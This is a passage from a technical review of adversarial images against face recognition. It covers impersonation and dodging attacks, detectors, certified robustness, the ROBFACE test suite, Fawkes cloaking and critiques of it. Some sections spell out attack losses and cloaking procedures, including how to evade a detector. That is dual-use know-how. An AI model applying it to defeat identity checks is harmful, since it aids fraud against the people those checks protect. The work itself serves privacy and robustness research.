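3. Freeze those embeddings and change a noisy latent in 35 steps, to lower the average of 1 minus the cosine similarity to the target person over three surrogates.

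The last stage also penalises changes in the generator's self-attention maps, which record how parts of the picture relate to each other. This keeps the face's structure close to the original. The learned embeddings help by making the generator preserve fine detail, including the adversarial changes.

The method impersonated its targets 79.2% of the time at a false acceptance rate of 1%, averaged over two datasets and four held-out recognisers. DiffProtect, an earlier diffusion method that did not address the problem, reached 51.1%, and DiffAM reached 77.9%. Salar and colleagues also tried changing the latents at several denoising steps instead of learning the embeddings. This raised success on MobileFace from 91.6% to 93.4%, but it made the images look less natural and took 23 seconds per image instead of 15.

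These results do not show that the finished images survive a purifier in front of the recogniser. The paper tests only blurs as defences of this kind, and they lowered success at most from 91.6% to 87.9% on MobileFace and from 59.5% to 57.3% on FaceNet. Related evidence comes from tools that aim to stop image generators from learning a person's face. *Fragile by Design* (2025) found that a generator could learn the face again after ordinary filters or DiffPure had cleaned the protected portraits.

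### Detecting altered photographs

A system can also reject any photograph that looks altered. Tremoço and colleagues gave competitors examples of ten attacks, then tested their detectors on a separate set that included attacks missing from the training data. The winning detector was a small convolutional network trained to identify the attack used on each image. It classified an image as altered or unaltered based on the sum of its scores for all ten attacks.

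| Detector | Altered images missed | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| BioLab-0 (winner) | 0.19% | 3.47% |
| BioLab-1 | 0.16% | 16.98% |
| Team-Roma | 8.73% | 0.43% |

The winner's AUC was 0.9995, which means it had a 99.95% chance of scoring a random altered image higher than a random clean one. Even so, false alarms would be a problem wherever attacks are rare. If one photograph in 10,000 were adversarial, the winning detector would flag about 347 clean photographs for every altered one. Kilany and Mahfouz describe a gentler use of detection, in which the system purifies only the flagged photographs.

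Detectors also miss some attacks. Team-Roma's AUC fell to 0.773 on faces behind a grid of black lines. A person would notice the grid at once, but it did not resemble the attacks in the detector's training set. Shapira and colleagues add that people also edit photographs harmlessly, for example with beauty filters, so a system can't simply reject every edited face.

An attacker with access to the detector can add its score h to the dodging loss:

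L(δ) = cos(f(x + δ), **r**) + λ [h(x + δ) − κ]₊

where κ is the score above which the detector raises an alarm. The image now has to satisfy two networks, which leaves fewer useful perturbations within the budget. The competition did not measure how much this helps the defender, because its organisers computed the attacks without using the detectors.

### What a certificate proves

The evidence for the defences described so far is that attacks on them failed, but a better search may succeed. A certificate is a proof that no search can succeed within a given distance, or radius, of an image. Finding the largest such radius is generally infeasible for large networks, so practical methods prove a smaller one. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey of networks designed to provide such proofs, defines certified accuracy as the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and certifies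 at a given radius. This share is a lower bound on the network's real robustness.

#### Smoothing the match decision

Randomised smoothing can certify the decisions of almost any network. With the reference photograph and the threshold fixed, it works as follows:

1. Make many copies of the probe, and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value.
2. Find the share p of the noisy copies that match the reference.
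3. Declare a match if p is above one half.

The system's decision then cannot change for any perturbation with an ℓ2 norm below

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) proved the tight form of this guarantee for classifiers. *Double Down on Defense* (2026) states it for a match decision with a fixed reference, though for perceptual hashes, which are short codes for finding copies of a picture, and not for faces.

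The proof works because a small shift changes a broad cloud of noise very little. A perturbation δ moves the centre of the cloud by ‖δ‖. In the worst case, a flat boundary separates matches from non-matches and the cloud moves straight towards it. The share of matches then falls from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ), which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than R. For example, with σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, R is 0.25 × 2.33 = 0.58. Nobody can test every possible noisy copy, so p has to be a cautious estimate from a sample, and the guarantee holds with a chosen level of confidence.

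#### Smoothing the embedding

Another option is to average the embeddings of the noisy copies and compare the average with the reference. *Smoothed Embeddings for Certified Few-Shot Learning* (2022) derived an ℓ2 certificate of this kind for classifiers that learn each class from a few examples. If every embedding has length 1, a perturbation can move the average by at most about 0.8‖δ‖/σ. Turning a vector of length ℓ through an angle α of less than 90° requires moving its tip by at least ℓ sin α, so the match is safe if

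‖δ‖ < σ ℓ sin α / 0.8

Suppose two photographs of a person have a similarity of 0.47 and the threshold is 0.18. To reach the threshold, the embedding has to turn by 17.6°, whose sine is 0.30. The average of vectors of length 1 can't be longer than 1, so with σ = 0.25 the certified radius is less than 0.1.

*Towards Certifiably Robust Face Recognition* (Paik, Kim and colleagues, 2024) uses a 1-Lipschitz network instead of noise, so a perturbation can't move the embedding further than it moves the image. The same geometry then gives a radius of ℓ sin α, so a longer embedding is safer. Paik and colleagues found that ordinary face recognition training produces very small radii in such a network. This is probably because the usual losses depend only on the embedding's direction, not its length. They therefore propose a training method that yields larger radii.

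#### How small the radius is

A perturbation that changes all 37,632 values of a 112×112 crop by 8/255 has an ℓ2 norm of 194 × 8/255, or about 6.1. With a budget of 16/255, the norm is 12.2. A certificate with a radius of 0.58 therefore rules out successful attacks only for pixel budgets up to about 0.76/255. Certifying a radius of 6.1 with p = 0.99 would require a σ of 2.6, and noise with a standard deviation 2.6 times the range from black to white would make any face unrecognisable.

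Measured results on faces are in the same small range. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports certified accuracy on CelebA photographs of 62.3% at a radius of 0.5 and 36.9% at a radius of 1.0. Spread evenly over a 112×112 crop, a radius of 1.0 would allow a change of only about 1.3 levels per pixel value. The paper also tested classification rather than face matching.

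A small certified radius doesn't prove that a network is easy to fool. *Towards Assessing and Characterizing the Semantic Robustness of Face Recognition* (2022) applied smoothing to three recognisers, for edits that change a face's features but preserve its identity. The recognisers had resisted many of the paper's attacks, but their certified accuracy was very low. The paper infers that stronger attacks could fool them, but a missing certificate doesn't show whether such attacks exist. In *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026), which tested a much simpler task with handwritten digits, the smallest successful attacks found were on average 3.4 times as large as the certified radius.

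A certificate can rule out every attack within its radius, which a failed search can't do. If a smoothed system certifies a match at a radius of 0.5, no perturbation with a smaller norm will dodge it, whatever surrogates, loss or number of steps the maker of the image uses. The maker has to change the image more or give up on that system. The proof covers only that recogniser with its noise and threshold, that photograph and that reference. It doesn't cover makeup or a generator's edit that changes the pixels by more than the radius. It also has little bearing on the synthetic faces of Kim and colleagues, which don't start from a photograph that the system already handles correctly.

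### Testing recognisers with a fixed set of images

Running a full gradient attack on every new recogniser is slow and requires access to the network. *A Test Suite for Efficient Robustness Evaluation of Face Recognition Systems* (Zhang and Sun, 2025) presents a faster alternative called ROBFACE, a fixed suite of adversarial images designed to transfer between networks. A tester only has to run the images through a recogniser and count how many it handles correctly, so the method also works on systems whose gradients are private.

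On nine standard networks, ROBFACE's scores correlated at 0.90 to 0.99 with robustness measured by PGD, and the test was about 200 times faster. That is strong evidence that ROBFACE can rank ordinary recognisers. But Zhang and Sun computed the images on a single network and tuned them on five, and none of the nine had a defence against adversarial images. A recogniser could score well because it differs from the network used to make the images, even if an attack using its own gradients would easily fool it. ROBFACE might also rank adversarially trained networks differently from PGD.

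Developers can also train a network on a published suite. When Zhang and Sun fine-tuned one on ROBFACE's images, its score rose from 0 to 0.98, but it scored only 0.52 on a new version of the suite generated with a different random seed. Nearly half of the apparent gain therefore depended on the particular images, so a fair test requires newly generated images that the developer has not seen.

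## Why no image can be guaranteed to fool every network

Like ROBFACE's published images, an altered photograph stays the same once someone posts it, while developers can keep changing the networks that examine it. A success rate measures how such photographs did on particular networks, but people who rely on the alteration usually want to know that it will work on any network, including future ones.

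### One image, every recogniser

For dodging, the guarantee would be that, for every recogniser f in some class C,

cos(f(P_f(x + δ)), f(P_f(r))) < τ_f

Here P_f and τ_f are f's front end and threshold, and r is a reference photograph of the subject. A complete guarantee would also cover every r the system might hold.

White-box attacks have found that, for nearly every ordinary recogniser, some small perturbation fools it. The guarantee needs one perturbation that fools every recogniser, which doesn't follow. Every lock has a key, but that doesn't mean one key opens every lock. (A certificate makes the opposite kind of promise, since it covers every perturbation within a radius but only one recogniser.)

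How much the guarantee promises depends on the class C:

| Class C | How someone could establish the guarantee |
|---|---|
| One recogniser at hand | Run the image through it |
| Ten recognisers at hand | Run the image through all ten |
| Every recogniser in use today | Test a sample, which gives only a probability |
| Every recogniser that anyone builds in the next ten years | No test today can do it |
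| Every possible accurate recogniser | Nobody can, because the guarantee is false |

The last row has a short proof. For any accurate recogniser f, there is another recogniser, f′, that gives the same embedding as f for every crop except that of the altered photograph, for which it returns the embedding of the reference photograph. The similarity between the two photographs is then 1, so the dodge fails. Because f′ differs from f on only one crop, its error rates on ordinary photographs are practically the same, so the guarantee fails even if it is limited to accurate recognisers.

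Nobody would build f′ as described, because its developer would already need to have the altered photograph and know who is in it. But training a network on the output of a public protection tool is similar, on a larger scale.

The class also has to cover front ends, because changing the front end alone can undo a dodge, as Parlayıcı and colleagues found with MI-FGSM.

### Could a recogniser do what people do?

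A less contrived argument starts from the purpose of the photograph. What follows is a reconstruction of the reasoning, not the wording of any one paper:

1. The altered photograph must still be recognisable to people, or there is little point in posting it.
2. People recognise the face from information in the picture, so some possible recogniser could do the same.
3. That recogniser would match the photograph to its subject, so the photograph does not fool every possible recogniser.

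The conclusion follows if both premises are true and "recognisable" means the same thing throughout. Most of the difficulty is in that word.

The first premise is true of a holiday picture meant for friends, but not of methods that replace the face with a stranger's, so the argument doesn't apply to them. Someone willing to give up the likeness may therefore be able to get a strong guarantee.

The argument also depends on how familiar the human recogniser is with the subject. Psychologists have long found that people recognise familiar faces well, even in poor pictures, but make many mistakes when they compare two photographs of a stranger. A friend has seen the face in many kinds of light and from many angles. If the premise is only that friends can recognise the subject, the argument shows only that a recogniser with as much experience of the face could do so too. A company with hundreds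 of labelled photographs of that person might come close to that level of experience, but a system with one passport photograph might not.

If the premise is instead that people who don't know the subject can match the altered photograph to another picture of the subject, it may be false even for the unaltered photograph. A recogniser that only copied an average person's judgement of unfamiliar faces would also make far too many false matches to run at a FAR of one in a million.

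Friends can also use the subject's hair and clothes, the kitchen in the background and the name on the account to tell who is in the picture. The front end removes most of these cues, so friends recognizing the subject doesn't prove that the aligned crop contains enough information to identify the face.

The second premise is hard to deny if it means that such a recogniser is possible. But we can't infer from it when anyone will build one, how much it will cost, or whether current training methods would produce it.

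I think most users of these tools would agree that they don't need to fool every possible recogniser, because only the ones in use can identify anybody.

It narrows C to perhaps a few hundred systems. The person posting the photograph still cannot test most of them, and the list will be different next year.

### What tests on a few networks can show

Suppose an image fools all 20 networks in a test, and that the tester drew the networks at random from those in use. Let p be the share of networks in use that the image fails to fool. The chance of 20 successes in a row is (1 − p)²⁰, which falls below 5% once p exceeds

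1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 13.9%

The test therefore rules out a failure rate above about 14% at 95% confidence, but it can't rule out a lower one. The same calculation for other numbers of networks gives:

| Networks tested, all fooled | Highest failure rate still compatible with the result |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 4 | 53% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |

The limit stays above zero for any finite number of networks. In leave-one-out testing, each altered image is tested on only one unseen network, which is the case in the first row.

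Even these limits assume that the tested networks are drawn at random. Researchers test the networks they can obtain, and many of those share an architecture or a training set, so testing ten of them gives less information than testing ten independent draws. The sample also can't include a network that nobody has built yet. The theory of ensemble attacks has the same weakness, because it assumes that all the networks come from one distribution.

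Papers also tend to report each network separately. Imagine 100 altered photographs and ten networks, each of which 90 of the photographs fool. If the same ten photographs fail every time, the other 90 fool all ten networks. If a different ten fail on each network, not one photograph fools them all. The joint success rate can therefore be anything from 0% to 90%. If the outcomes were independent, it would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. In general, with a success rate of pᵢ on network i,

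1 − Σᵢ (1 − pᵢ) ≤ joint success rate ≤ the smallest pᵢ

where a negative value on the left counts as zero.

FaceCloak's results show how wide this range can be. With ArcFace as the surrogate, Yahn and colleagues measured success rates between 77.2% and 96.9% on six networks. The six failure rates add up to 87.3%, so the share of searches in which the mask would work on all six networks is between 12.7% and 77.2%. If failures were independent across networks, it would be 38%. If success means keeping the subject out of the top five, the range is 0% to 70.1%. The true share is probably higher than it would be under independence, because some photographs are likely to be hard to protect on any network, but confirming this would require counting the searches in which the mask worked on all six.

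A company that runs several networks on the same photograph needs only one of them to identify the person. Protection therefore depends on how often an image fools all of them at once (the joint rate).

### Fawkes and the cloaked photograph

The best-known protection tool of this kind is Fawkes, which had half a million downloads by April 2021. In *Fawkes*, Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020) considered a tracker who collects labelled photographs from the web and later tries to identify a new, unaltered picture, such as a frame from a street camera. Since the user can't alter the new picture, they alter, or "cloak", the photographs they post so that the tracker learns the wrong embedding for their name.

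Fawkes makes the cloaks as follows:

1. Pick some people at random from a public collection, and choose as the target the one whose average embedding is farthest from the user's photographs.
2. Pair each of the user's photographs x with a photograph t of the target.
3. Use 1,000 steps of Adam to minimise ‖f(t) − f(x + δ)‖ + λ max(D(x, x + δ) − ρ, 0).

D measures structural difference (DSSIM), and the penalty begins only when D exceeds the budget ρ, usually 0.007. The target person just sets the direction of the search. The tracker's system doesn't have to contain that person, as long as it contains somebody whose embedding is closer to the user's real face than the cloaked photographs are.

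When the tracker used the same network as the user, the cloaks worked every time. They moved the embedding much less on other networks, so Shan and colleagues computed them on adversarially trained surrogates. Protection then reached 95% to 100% for every pairing of four networks, all of which the team had trained itself using two architectures and two face collections.

They also tested three commercial services of the time, uploading 50 cloaked photographs of one team member and searching with 32 unaltered ones. Ordinary cloaks protected the person 100% of the time on Microsoft's service, 34% on Amazon's and 0% on Face++. Cloaks made with the adversarially trained surrogate protected the person 100% of the time on all three.

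In the same paper, Shan and colleagues found that protection fell below 39% if more than 15% of the user's photographs in the tracker's collection were uncloaked. They proposed adding a second account under another name, with pictures altered to resemble the user's real embedding, so that the tracker would match new photographs to that account instead. This kept protection above 87% with up to 31% of the photographs uncloaked, if the user knew the tracker's network. When the pictures had to work for four candidate networks, average protection stayed above 65%.

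Fawkes cloaks worked 64% of the time against a tracker whose network had undergone much more adversarial training than the user's, although a more visible cloak restored full protection. The researchers wrote that they did not believe Fawkes was future-proof.

### The photograph is fixed and the recogniser is not

In *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) used that admission to argue against the whole approach. They describe a game played in rounds. In each round, users alter and post new photographs, and the tracker adds these to its collection. Users can improve their tool for the next round, but they can't change the photographs already collected, which the tracker can reprocess with any new network.

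A tracker needs only one network that resists the alterations. If a network built in 2026 resists those made in 2021, the tracker can use the photographs from 2021 and ignore everything posted since. Faces change slowly enough that a system with photographs of someone at 20 can often recognise them at 30, so an alteration has to fool every network the tracker tries over those ten years. If the tracker tried one new network a year, and each had an independent 20% chance of defeating the alteration, the chance of fooling all ten would be about 11%.

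The researchers tested this on over 50,000 FaceScrub photographs of 530 celebrities. They treated one celebrity at a time as the user and altered all of that person's posted photographs, which were 70% of their pictures. The rest stayed unaltered and served as probes. The tracker gave each probe the name of the person in the closest gallery photograph. The results are averages over 20 users, and a higher error rate means better protection.

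#### Retraining against the tools

Fawkes and LowKey raised the error rate of WebFace, an ordinary network of the time, from 8% to between 55% and 77%. The tracker then took photographs of 265 other people, altered many of them with the same tools, and fine-tuned the network to give the altered and unaltered versions the same name. The tracker did not need to know how the tools worked, because both were public and it could simply run them.

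After 500 training steps, users of the tools were no harder to identify than anyone else. The retrained network also resisted the tools on PubFig, a second set of celebrities, without further training. This retraining was much easier than ordinary adversarial training because the perturbations were already final, whereas ordinary adversarial training has to prepare a network for attacks that use its own gradients.

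A tool could give each user a secret random element, so that training on one user's photographs would not help with another's. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues call this an open problem and add that it would not stop a tracker who waits for better networks.

#### Detecting the alterations

The tracker can also look for altered photographs and discard them, keeping any unaltered ones. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues fine-tuned a small image classifier on photographs of 25 people and tested it on 20 others. For both tools at full strength, 99.8% of the photographs the classifier flagged were altered (precision), and it flagged 99.8% of the altered ones (recall).

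As with the competition detectors, false alarms would be a bigger problem if altered photographs were rare. If one photograph in a thousand were altered, about two-thirds of the flags would be false alarms. This matters little to a tracker with plenty of photographs, but it would matter to someone trying to identify the tools' users. Detectors trained on one tool's images also varied in how well they detected another's. A detector trained on Fawkes images found 99.8% of LowKey's, while one trained on LowKey images found only 43.9% of Fawkes's.

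#### Waiting for better networks

A tracker who knows nothing about the tools can still benefit from progress in recognition. The first public version of Fawkes substantially raised the error rate only on WebFace, the network it used as its surrogate. The April 2021 update raised the error rate to 100% on its new surrogate, Celeb1M, and also worked on VGG-Face, FaceNet and ArcFace. It failed on MagFace, a recogniser from March 2021, and on a version of CLIP fine-tuned on faces. LowKey worked on MagFace but not on the fine-tuned CLIP.

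The experiments show that the tools failed on unfamiliar networks, including kinds that were new at the time. They are weaker evidence about the effect of time than they first appear, because MagFace came out a month before the Fawkes update that failed against it, and CLIP appeared in the same month as LowKey.

The CLIP result also involved some tuning. Fine-tuning on faces alone made CLIP accurate but removed most of its resistance. The researchers therefore mixed the old and new weights:

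θ = 0.6 θ_tuned + 0.4 θ_CLIP

LowKey doubled this network's error rate, from 8% on unaltered photographs to 16%, but the network still identified the user in 84% of searches. If the researchers chose the value 0.6 by looking at results on LowKey's images, a tracker who had never heard of LowKey could not have chosen it that way.

Object classifiers offered a longer timeline. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues computed adversarial images on four classifiers available in 2015, with a budget of 16/255, and tested them on later ones. These are some of the accuracies:

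| Classifier | Date | Ordinary images | Adversarial images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | December 2015 | 76% | 8% |
| Dual Path Network | July 2017 | 80% | 25% |
| WSL-ResNeXt-101 | May 2018 | 85% | 49% |
| SSL-ResNeXt-101 | May 2019 | 82% | 26% |
| ViT-16 | October 2020 | 83% | 57% |

The images clearly became less effective over five years, but not steadily. The classifier from May 2019 did worse than the one from a year earlier, and even the vision transformer lost 26 points. The researchers overstate these results when they describe the attack as nearly ineffective on later models. A newer network is more likely to resist an old image, but no particular network is guaranteed to.

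A later network can resist existing adversarial images without being robust in general, because it only has to respond differently to the perturbations in those images. The fine-tuned CLIP, for example, was still vulnerable to new adversarial images made for it.

#### Old photographs and unprotected ones

Updating the tool doesn't repair photographs already online. The error rate on Celeb1M was 100% when users altered their photographs with only the updated version of Fawkes, but 6% when they altered half with the first version and half with the update. The tracker gives each new picture the identity of its closest match, so it can find the user through the weakly protected half.

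Radiya-Dixit and colleagues found that adding a single unaltered photograph to a gallery of altered ones also greatly reduced the protection. Most adults already have unaltered photographs online, posted by themselves or by friends. A tracker could even restrict its gallery to pictures from before the first protection tools appeared. Even a perfect perturbation would then not help anyone whose face was already on the web.

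#### Two networks together

A tracker might hesitate to adopt a resistant network if it were less accurate on people who hadn't altered their photographs, and the fine-tuned CLIP was slightly less accurate than the best recognisers. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues therefore ran MagFace first and used a resistant network only if MagFace's closest match was weak. Fewer than 2% of unaltered photographs needed the second network. The combination resisted the tools and was at least as accurate as MagFace alone.

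This works because an altered photograph's embedding is usually far from everyone's, so a new picture of the user has no close match. Users could respond by making their photographs match one another's faces, so that the tracker would confidently find the wrong match. But they would have to cooperate, and the tracker could check whether the matching photograph was altered.

The experiments also make the tracker's job easier by using curated pictures of celebrities and protecting only one user at a time. In other ways they favour the user, who doesn't face an unknown front end and counts as protected even if the right name comes second. The argument about timing doesn't depend on these details. It shows that the tracker can make repeated attempts to identify the person in a photograph that can't change, and the experiments show that some attempts succeed, but this doesn't prove that protection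 must fail.

### When the person altering the image moves second

Someone who alters an image at the moment of recognition acts after the operator has chosen a network. A fraudster who injects an image into an identity check, or someone who walks past a camera in face paint, can adapt to that network and needs to succeed only at that moment. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues accept that such attacks favour the person making the image.

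Designing a perturbation after the network has been trained helps only someone who can learn about that network, through its weights, a good surrogate or repeated queries. It still gives no guarantee across networks, because the operator may have replaced the recogniser since the last query. The advantage can also be lost later if the operator keeps the footage. The face paint in it can no longer be changed, just like the cloak on a posted photograph, and the operator can run a later network on it.

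### What partial protection is worth

Protection that fails eventually may still be useful before then. Lagogiannis, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *AuraMask*, accept the criticism that these tools offer no strong guarantee, but argue that it applies a standard meant for defenders with ample resources. An individual facing a government or a large company may reasonably settle for less. They name four aims:

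- **Cover:** an unaltered picture from a street camera is less likely to match the person's posts.
- **Time:** a tracker who has to examine individual cases can't process millions of faces as quickly.
- **Deniability:** someone can plausibly say that they just like how a filter looks.
- **Protest:** the number of people who use such tools is evidence that surveillance troubles them.

Cover and delay are compatible with the argument about timing, since neither has to last. Protest doesn't require the alteration to work at all.

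Their own tool imitates popular photo filters while changing the embedding. They compared it with Fawkes and LowKey by checking how often a network still matched an altered photograph to its own original. "Moon" is a black-and-white filter:

| Tool | ArcFace | VGGFace2 | FaceNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| LowKey | 97.4% | 97.0% | 47.0% |
| Fawkes, strongest setting | 86.4% | 99.7% | 51.9% |
| Moon, trained on ArcFace | 0.8% | 99.6% | 87.4% |
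| Moon, trained on ArcFace and VGGFace2 | 1.1% | 7.7% | 9.6% |

LowKey did far worse here than in its designers' own tests. This may be partly because this test used a central crop of the photograph without detecting the face. In a second test on Labeled Faces in the Wild, which did crop to the face, the filters trained on two networks performed about as well as LowKey and better than Fawkes. All three networks date from before 2020, so this 2026 comparison does not show how the older tools perform on current recognisers.

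In a study with 630 participants, people generally found the filters more acceptable than Fawkes and LowKey, but they saw only the versions trained on ArcFace alone, which barely worked on other networks. The stronger versions sometimes distort the nose or leave ghostly features around the face. The filters protect less when both photographs carry the same one, so a tracker could weaken the protection by applying a public filter to its reference photograph before searching. Using different filters on different photographs kept more of the protection, but Lagogiannis and colleagues say the security of such a scheme still needs testing.

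Fawkes can also help against a threat it was not designed for, in which attackers rebuild a face from a leaked embedding and use it to pass a recognition check. In *Realistic Face Reconstruction from Facial Embeddings via Diffusion Models* (2026), cloaking the original photographs considerably reduced the attackers' success on several recognisers, but their success remained high on MobileFace.

The argument about timing suggests that any single photograph is likely to be best protected on the day it goes online. Ben Zhao, one of Fawkes's designers, told the University of Chicago's computer science department that people might find short-term countermeasures but that tools like Fawkes would matter in the long run. He could still be right about the tools, because their designers can keep updating them for new photographs.

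The value of temporary protection depends on what the user would have done without it. Someone who would have posted the picture anyway loses little by altering it and may gain some months or years of cover. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues are more concerned about people who would otherwise have kept their photographs offline. If the tool persuades them to post, they will have less privacy than before once a network can recognize them despite the alteration. The researchers conclude that people need laws restricting face recognition. Lagogiannis and colleagues defend the tools, provided users learn about their limits.
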